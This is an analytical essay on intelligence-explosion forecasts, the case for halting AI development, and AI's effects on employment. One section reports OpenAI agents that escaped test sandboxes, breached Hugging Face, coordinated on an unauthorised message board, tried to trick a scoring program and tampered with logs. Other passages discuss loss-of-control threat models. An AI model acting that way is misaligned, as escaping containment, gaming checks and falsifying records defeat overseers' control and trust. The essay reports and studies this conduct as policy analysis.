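METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't judge the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. Waiting for full automation would therefore be a mistake. Full automation would still matter a great deal in the equation, because while people do an essential part of the work, their number limits *R*.

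Forecasts differ mainly on how soon that human part will disappear. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. In June, Anthropic thought a stall unlikely. It expected to be entering a period in which AI does most of the work and people still set directions, and called AI systems that build their own successors plausible but not inevitable. Both forecasts assume that trends will continue, which Thorstad's population example warns against. His doubts about machines orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence are about as strong as they were in 2024, because nothing observed since then is evidence of what happens after many doublings. The Asilomar panel's scepticism in 2009 made it respectable to doubt that AI could speed up AI research at all, but that doubt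 is much harder to hold now.

The probability *p* in the likelihood premise therefore depends heavily on what counts as an intelligence explosion. One can reasonably argue from the same measurements for either a one in ten or a one in two chance of a few self-driven doublings within the next several years. An estimate of one in a thousand would require confidence that research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, and the measurements so far don't justify that confidence.

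## Whether an intelligence explosion would justify a halt

If governments could stop AI development everywhere at once and nobody cheated, the severity premise would be the main one left to assess. That assumption is generous, but it separates whether a halt would be right from whether anyone could bring one about.

The argument for a halt needs a premise about what fast progress would lead to, because speed is not a harm in itself. If AI software became a thousand times more efficient within six years, and people could still inspect it, correct it and switch it off, many of the results would be welcome. Some people fear that AI systems would escape control, that is, pursue goals their developers did not intend and be able to stop anyone from correcting them. Others fear that the systems would still obey their owners, but that laws, defences and public debate could not keep up with what the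 owners did with them.

The fear that institutions can't keep up with AI depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to write a rule and bring it into force. If AI software doubles in efficiency every year, it will be 2.8 times as efficient when the rule takes effect as when the regulator started. If it doubles every 3.4 months, it will be 39 times as efficient. Either a slowdown or a faster regulator would ease this problem, so it is hard to justify an open-ended halt on these grounds.

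Loss of control would be a problem at any speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a halt, argue that developers train AI systems to behave well without knowing what goals the training produces. Developers can correct a mistake in a weak system, but a system far more capable than people could stop them, so they would have to succeed on the first attempt. Each step is open to doubt, since the unintended goals might be harmless, or several AI systems might keep one another in check. If the chance of an intelligence explosion is 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause human extinction is 10 per cent, the overall risk of extinction from an explosion is 3 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares put the second figure close to 100 per cent. Someone who agrees with them about how likely an explosion is, but puts the second figure at 2 per cent, may reach a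 very different view of a halt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented evidence on the control premise comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that take actions such as running programs to complete a task, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes, environments that are supposed to be sealed off, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model it used. OpenAI acknowledged the following week that the models were its own.

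Two METR employees then investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

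OpenAI also had warnings before the incident. Its technical report records that agents communicated through one of its internal systems in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage of that system in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company overlooked several such signs or did not act on them. The incident bears on both fears because the agents went well beyond their task and the people responsible for them were slow to notice.

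The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take power. The agents were trying to score well on a hacking test, which called for the skills they misused. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded from the records that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. The cause is also unknown. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has since called for much deeper access in such cases, including the ability to rerun the models and to search the training data for similar behaviour. Until someone runs those checks, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the behaviour came from a correctable fault in training or from something more general.

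In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) grants that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

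Amodei's inference holds if capability grows faster than containment improves, and OpenAI's missed warnings suggest that it might. But the same facts also support better sandboxes, closer monitoring and outside inspectors, all of which would sacrifice less than a halt. The incident should raise estimates of how often developers lose control of their systems, but it should raise the estimate of *q* by less, because breaking out of a test environment is much easier than surviving everything that governments and companies could do in response.

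### Acting before there is proof

Supporters of a halt argue that waiting for stronger evidence is too risky. Unmistakable proof that people cannot control AI might come only once an uncontrollable system exists. As an intelligence explosion accelerated, there would also be less and less time between a warning and a disaster. Unlike extinction, an unnecessary halt is a mistake that governments could reverse.

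Economists have a version of this argument. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that the best policy can be to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs, if the costs are partly irreversible. For example, suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Using it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 95 but reveals whether the technology is dangerous, people can avoid using a dangerous one, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 95, or about 90. If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth about 40, which is less than starting at once.

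Opponents reply that an argument from mere possibility would justify stopping almost anything. Gene editing or a radio message to other stars could conceivably end humanity. If any chance of extinction is enough to rule something out, both are ruled out. So is a halt to AI research, because it might conceivably lead to tyranny or war. This is a good objection to precaution as a general rule. To answer it, supporters of a halt have to show that the danger has a specific, partly observed mechanism and that delay would reduce the danger.

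Particle colliders fail that test. Some people feared that a collider would create something that destroyed the Earth, and physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the planet at higher energies for billions of years without doing so. AI has no comparable safety record, and part of the feared mechanism has been observed at Hugging Face. The case for precaution is considerably stronger for AI than for colliders. It is harder to establish whether delay would reduce the danger, and that question matters even more when delay has drawbacks.

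### What a year of delay costs

If advanced AI would prevent deaths, a halt would mean that more people die. Nick Bostrom stresses this in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 62 million a year, or between 0.7 and 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. Using the lower figure, and on the very optimistic assumption that advanced AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of 0.7 per cent of the people now living. To save as many of them in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

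The exact figure is slightly different, because someone who dies during the delay might have died anyway in the extinction. If the risk without delay is *x*, and a fraction *d* of people die each year, the delay must lower the risk by *d*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *d*). The required reduction falls as the risk rises, from 0.63 percentage points when *x* is 10 per cent to 0.35 when it is 50 per cent.

This calculation counts every death equally, however many years the person had left. Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose those who die during the delay would otherwise have lived ten more years, while extinction would take an average of forty years from everyone. If AI cured diseases but did not extend life beyond its present span, the break-even reduction would fall from 0.7 points to about a quarter of that. If AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old would lose as many future years as a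 child, and the break-even reduction would again be roughly 0.7 points. It also falls if new treatments need years of trials, or if existing AI systems, which would stay in use during a halt, provide some of those treatments anyway.

By this way of counting, even a halt that removed all the risk of extinction would eventually lead to more deaths than it prevented. It would reach that point after a little over four years if the risk is 3 per cent, as in the example above, and after fifteen years if the risk is 10 per cent. In practice, the benefit depends on how quickly alignment research lowers the risk. The table shows how high the risk must be for one more year of delay to be worthwhile.

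| Share of the remaining risk removed by a year of safety work | Another year pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.4 per cent |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent should therefore favour another year's halt if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and oppose it if safety work removes only a hundredth. Disagreement about whether the risk is 10 or 20 per cent matters less than it seems to, and less than disagreement about how useful alignment research is.

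### Counting people who do not exist yet

All of this leaves out future generations. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) cautiously estimates that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses ten trillion potential human lives. It still concludes that reducing the risk of never settling those galaxies matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could live there for a billion years, lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years of delay. A one-year delay would then break even if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, about seven million times less than the reduction needed when only living people count.

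A halt that nobody ever lifted might itself be an existential catastrophe, even though numbers like these seem to justify almost any measure that reduces the risk of extinction. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but had a 3 per cent chance of becoming permanent and keeping humanity on Earth, it would raise existential risk overall. In 2026 Bostrom lists permanence among the ways a pause could backfire, along with an enforcement apparatus that moves the world towards totalitarianism. Concern for future generations therefore supports a long delay much more clearly than it supports a halt without a condition for resuming.

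Many people don't accept that creating more happy lives is good in the way that saving lives is. Philosophers call this view person-affecting. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would still be a disaster, but it would have to be weighed against death from old age, because existing people benefit from advanced technology only if they live to see it. He works out that trade-off in his 2026 paper.

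### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation. Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that after a successful launch they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If AI raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

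The 97 per cent figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is based on averages and should not be taken as an acceptable risk. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. The paper's later models account for such caution and for the option of waiting to launch. In the simplest of these, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and the best launch date is the one that gives living people the most years on average.

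| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

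The first row will strike most readers as absurd. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best under the model despite an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, because a 20 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives more expected years than a certain 40. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the best choice becomes never launching when the risk is 50 per cent or above. Because a modest change in assumptions reverses the result, the model is a poor guide to policy at those levels of risk.

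Bostrom's short waits also depend on a high death rate. To get 40 years of remaining life from a constant rate, he must assume that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which would be about 560,000 a day rather than the 170,000 he cites. The real rate is about 0.7 per cent, because most people alive are fairly young. Using that rate in his formula raises the wait from eight months to about twelve years when the starting risk is 20 per cent and the yearly reduction is 10 per cent. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so 1 per cent may be fairer over such a period, but that still gives a wait of nearly nine years. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, launching at once is still the best choice under his formula.

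More elaborate versions distinguish the periods before and after AI reaches general human ability. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can study the actual system and get help from it. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models periodic safety tests and finds that launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than any fixed launch date.

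This argument favors a late pause over an early halt, and its weakness is the premise that researchers could control the AI systems. During an intelligence explosion, the most useful time to pause would be when AI systems were improving fastest and were hardest to contain. Researchers would also have to keep a highly capable system in a sandbox while they studied it, which OpenAI failed to do with weaker systems. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

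### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption per person. In one of his cases, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level and death has a value of zero. A year of life is then worth 6 today, 6.5 if everyone's consumption doubles, and only 7 if consumption becomes infinite.

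Suppose that AI would either make consumption infinite at once or kill everybody, and that *x* is the chance that it kills everybody. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *x*) × 7 is more than 6, which means *x* must be below 14 per cent. But people would also get richer without AI, at about 2 per cent a year. In Jones's model, this halves the gain from AI and lowers the limit to 7.1 per cent. The table lists this case as γ = 2, where γ measures how fast extra income loses its value.

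| γ | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. In the lower rows, no amount of wealth is worth more than a small risk of extinction. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 7.1 to 30 per cent, because a longer life and a lower chance of extinction both add years of life. If society gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 per cent when AI brings only wealth and rises to 91 per cent when it also lengthens lives.

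Jones and Bostrom therefore both imply that the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medical benefits, and very little on economic growth. Someone who expects advanced AI to make people rich but not much longer-lived should accept a risk of only a few per cent. The case for hurrying would weaken if specialised AI or ordinary research could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and says that a delay of 50 years might then make sense.

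In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many would find extinction much worse. He also leaves out spending on safety, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that a pause was the best policy under some assumptions.

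### What the extra time would be for

All of these calculations depend on what people would do during a delay. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they used "even an extra year or two" for alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

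Amodei's account of 2023 is plausible, but governments could have used an extra year to train inspectors or write the laws he now asks for. The comparison with bacteria may also apply to today's models. If AI systems in 2028 are as far beyond today's as today's are beyond those of 2023, a researcher in 2028 could dismiss current alignment work for the same reason. Amodei therefore needs some reason to think that present models have faults similar to those of the dangerous ones. Deliberate cheating, of the kind seen at Hugging Face, is a plausible example of such a fault.

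Amodei also calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which supports a longer stop than he wants. If he is right, alignment researchers could keep studying those models during a halt and would not need better ones for some time. The best reply is that findings from weaker models may not transfer to stronger ones, as happened in Anthropic's experiment on supervision. If such failures are common, safety work during a halt would slow down after a few years, and the remaining risk would fall only when researchers could study stronger systems.

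Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers could learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI systems helping them. Neither he nor Amodei can point to a measured rate of safety progress, and they disagree largely because their guesses about that rate differ.

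### Slow down, pause or stop

Some critics reject the premise and therefore do not address the question of timing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe AI as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread through institutions. They argue that a capable system is not automatically powerful, because people decide what it may do and can restrict its access, monitor it and keep backups. They would rather make society resilient to accidents than try to stop the technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He also sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, and expects engineers to build safe goals into future systems.

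The events at Hugging Face count somewhat against both views. The agents did their damage from inside a laboratory, before anyone had adopted them for ordinary work, so slow adoption offered no protection. They also did it without seeking to dominate anyone, because pursuing a high score was enough. But Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the failures were in sandboxing and monitoring, the ordinary controls they want improved. Their position supports a low *q* but not a *q* of zero, so the break-even calculation still applies.

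Amodei accepts the premise and wants a slowdown. In his September essay, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

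If a halt worked everywhere, authoritarian states would stop too, and the first of those reasons would disappear. Delay would mean losing real benefits, but in the break-even calculation a year of those benefits is worth less than a percentage point of extinction risk. His third reason, that safe AI is possible, doesn't settle how long it would take to learn to build it. Amodei's case against a halt therefore depends mostly on whether rivals would comply. Anthropic's investors would also hope for him to judge a halt undesirable, although he is asking for limits that would bind the company too.

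Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. He wants to prevent the development of AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. That condition is demanding, and as with the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025, the pause would become permanent if people never agreed that they had met it.

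The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants AI companies to stop, each on its own if necessary. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 does not remove the danger, so the driver has to stop. When Amodei offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström changed the slower speed in his analogy from 50 to 85. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He has also called the arguments for speed in Bostrom's 2026 paper abhorrent.

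Häggström's image of driving through fog supports stopping, but it assumes that a stationary car is safe. Bostrom's heart patient is a reminder that 62 million people would die during each year of a halt. And unlike fog, which lifts on its own, the danger from AI will fall only if researchers learn more. Häggström's moral principle is a stronger argument than his image. A company that believes its work is likely to kill everyone could hardly defend continuing merely because a competitor would otherwise do the same. The principle has less force for a company that puts the risk at 2 per cent and believes it is reducing that risk.

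Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms worldwide. Even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their proposal follows from their estimate of the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and only people alive today count, a starting risk of 10 per cent justifies a delay of about four years, and a starting risk of 90 per cent about 25 years. Concern for future generations would lengthen both delays. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent therefore has good reason to support a pause of several years, provided that the halt is effective and safety research progresses during it. Justifying an open-ended halt requires either a much higher estimate of the risk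 or much more weight on people not yet born, and either way there must be some way to decide when to end it.

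## How likely rapid technological unemployment is

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of technological unemployment, which he expected to be temporary. Popular fears often rest on what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that the economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that each task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. Suppose a bakery buys a machine that halves the number of bakers it needs per loaf. If the price of bread then falls, customers may buy more bread, or they may buy the same amount and have money left to spend on something else, which somebody has to produce.

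*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that roughly 60 per cent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. So the amount of work is not fixed, but enough new work may not appear in time, and the people who lose their jobs may not be able to do it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread, even though the economy as a whole went on to employ far more people.

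### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In 2019 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a model that treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also lowers production costs, which leaves customers and firms with more to spend, partly on work that people still do (the productivity effect). Demand for labour also rises when new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect).

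In a simple version of the model, every task receives the same share of spending, so that

total wages = output × share of tasks that people do.

Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of tasks, so total wages are 60. Machines then take a tenth of those tasks, which lowers the share to 54 per cent. If output rises by 5 per cent, total wages fall to 56.7. Without new tasks for people, output would have to rise by 11 per cent to keep total wages at 60. But if new tasks bring the share back up to 58 per cent, the 5 per cent rise is enough to lift total wages to 60.9. Automation is therefore worst for workers when it saves little money. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one attendant. Three jobs are lost, and the saving may be too small to create many elsewhere.

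Total wages can fall because fewer people work or because each worker earns less. The model doesn't determine which will happen. Where pay adjusts easily, automation may lower wages and leave unemployment almost unchanged.

### If AI takes the new tasks as well

The economist Anton Korinek thinks that AI could break the historical pattern. If companies build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people do, he does not expect workers to benefit eventually, as they did from the Industrial Revolution. Tawil quotes his suggestion that it's possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". In the model, machines would do each new task as soon as it appeared, so the share of tasks that people do could only fall. If that share fell from 60 to 30 per cent, output would have to double to keep total wages the same. If it fell to 6 per cent, output would have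 to grow tenfold.

An intelligence explosion might produce growth on that scale, so wages could hold up for a while even as people did less and less of the work. Growth would stop protecting wages once machines could do everything. If the compute to replace an hour of someone's work cost two dollars, no employer would have an economic reason to pay that person more than two dollars an hour. Amadori and colleagues note that some experts expect an economy in which people take part only as consumers and owners of capital.

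Amodei shares the older worry that AI affects many fields at once. He adds that AI has improved within a few years and that its weaknesses are disappearing quickly, whereas earlier technologies improved over decades and left people obvious work, such as loading and operating the machines.

Economists have several replies. One relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse at everything, as long as the better worker's time is scarce. If compute is scarce, companies will use it where AI's lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but the two-dollar example shows that the pay could be very low.

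Other economists expect spending to shift towards things people want from other people, such as therapy, hospitality and crafts, and towards physical work that robots do badly. That seems likely, though a redundant financial analyst may make a poor nurse or electrician, and wages in those jobs would fall if millions of people moved into them at once. Autor argues that demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless, so people would buy much more of them if they cost less. This is doubtful for some services. As Tawil remarks, firms might not sue twice as often if legal services cost half as much.

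Many tasks are also hard to separate from one another. A financial manager may want the analyst who built a spreadsheet to explain its assumptions and argue about the investment. This protects some jobs from full automation, but an employer could still manage with one analyst instead of three.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes much further than these economists, writing that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He invests in technology companies, and his claim rests on history that may not apply to a machine able to learn new tasks. Autor is more careful and calls his hopeful account an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. Korinek is probably right about an economy in which machines can do everything more cheaply than people. The replies apply to the period before that point, which could last for decades. Unemployment during that period depends largely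 on how fast automation happens.

### Why speed matters

The table multiplies the share of workers that machines displace each year, beyond ordinary turnover, by the time each takes to find other work. The result is how many percentage points this displacement adds to the unemployment rate once the flow is steady.

| Share displaced each year | Three-month search | Six-month search | One-year search |
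|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose AI eventually displaces 40 per cent of all workers. If this takes forty years and each person needs six months to find a new job, it adds half a percentage point to unemployment. If the same displacement takes four years and each person needs a year to find a new job, it adds ten points, twenty times as much.

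The search would probably take longer in the faster case, because displaced workers would compete for the same openings. In October 2026 US employers had 7.7 million openings, or 1.09 for every unemployed person, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. If another 17 million people, about 10 per cent of the US labour force, were looking for work and openings did not increase, there would be about one opening for every three unemployed people. New kinds of work also appear slowly. In figures that Esposito and Zhang take from Autor's data, job titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent of labour in 2000, or little more than one percentage point a year. An economy that displaced 10 per cent of its workers every year would therefore depend heavily on their moving into existing occupations.

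Esposito and Zhang built a model to show how AI can cut jobs before it creates them. A company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions with fewer staff almost immediately. Someone who uses AI to start a business still has to test the product, find buyers and expand before hiring many people. In their simulation, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of a per cent, and hours recover after about seven years. The model uses assumed values, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company, and Esposito also has a university post.

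The calculation also leaves out workers who give up looking for a job, because they no longer count as unemployed. It also misses young people who are not hired because AI led employers to create fewer openings, since they have not lost a job. Most of the evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns these young people.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company ADP for firms it served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could do or speed up, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

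They found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

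The gap amounts to at most 1.2 per cent of all the jobs in the sample, and does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers are unemployed. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and the two most exposed groups employed about 57 per cent of them at the start. The gap also took more than three and a half years to build up, so even if AI caused all of it, the loss is roughly a third of a per cent of jobs a year. It arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them no more often than others.

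Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were responsible. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their findings descriptive, not causal, and write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

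One reason for doubt is that exposed occupations employ many more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons, including disrupted schooling during the pandemic. In the researchers' longer sample, which starts in 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points. That adjustment may also remove some of AI's effect, since AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The true effect could lie between the two figures, or outside them if something else also affected employment.

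Firms that use ADP may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey explain part of the difference. The main ADP sample also excludes firms founded after 2021, so it leaves out young people who found work at new companies.

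### Remote work and the problem of timing

The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, report a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work. They argue that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and train, and therefore less attractive to hire. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025.

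Lambert and Schindler compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI or in suitability for remote work. Taken separately, each measure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the association with remote work remained, while the one with AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

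Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the ADP records, but allowing for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and job advertisements. The studies also measure different outcomes. The junior share of hires can fall because firms recruit more senior people, even if they recruit just as many juniors. The dispute is unresolved, and comparisons between occupations may never settle it, because too few jobs are highly exposed to AI but hard to do remotely.

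The timing suggests that AI is not the whole explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Employ America, a research group, adds that recent graduates' unemployment had been worsening relative to other workers' since early 2021, while only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the Stanford researchers have since acknowledged that meaningful effects may have begun as late as 2024. A later start would fit the spread of AI better, but other causes would then have to explain the first two years of the decline. None of this explains why the gap kept widening in 2025 and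 2026, when remote work was no longer new. Remote work may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not behind the weak job market for young graduates, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That points to a general slowdown in hiring, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates.

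Studies outside the United States are also divided. Lambert and Schindler describe research by Bouke Klein Teeselink that found British firms with high exposure to AI reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. That research may have the same difficulty with remote work. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of who actually used AI to official records of pay and hours, and found little effect on either two years after ChatGPT appeared. Their study is better evidence about workers who use AI than a comparison of occupations by exposure, but a study of people in work can miss people who were never hired. It also ends before the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared.

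### The US labour market in late 2026

Total employment figures show no sign yet of mass job loss, although hiring is weak. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October. But the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent, from 4.1 per cent in October and 4.5 per cent a year earlier.

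The Straits Times reports that retirements and tighter immigration have reduced the number of new jobs the economy needs each month to keep up with the working-age population, from more than 150,000 in 2024 to between 0 and 40,000 now. A loss of 6,000 jobs is therefore less alarming than it would have been two years ago. The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks. About 0.9 million fewer people were unemployed than a year before, but the labour force had shrunk by about a million, so the number of people in work had hardly changed.

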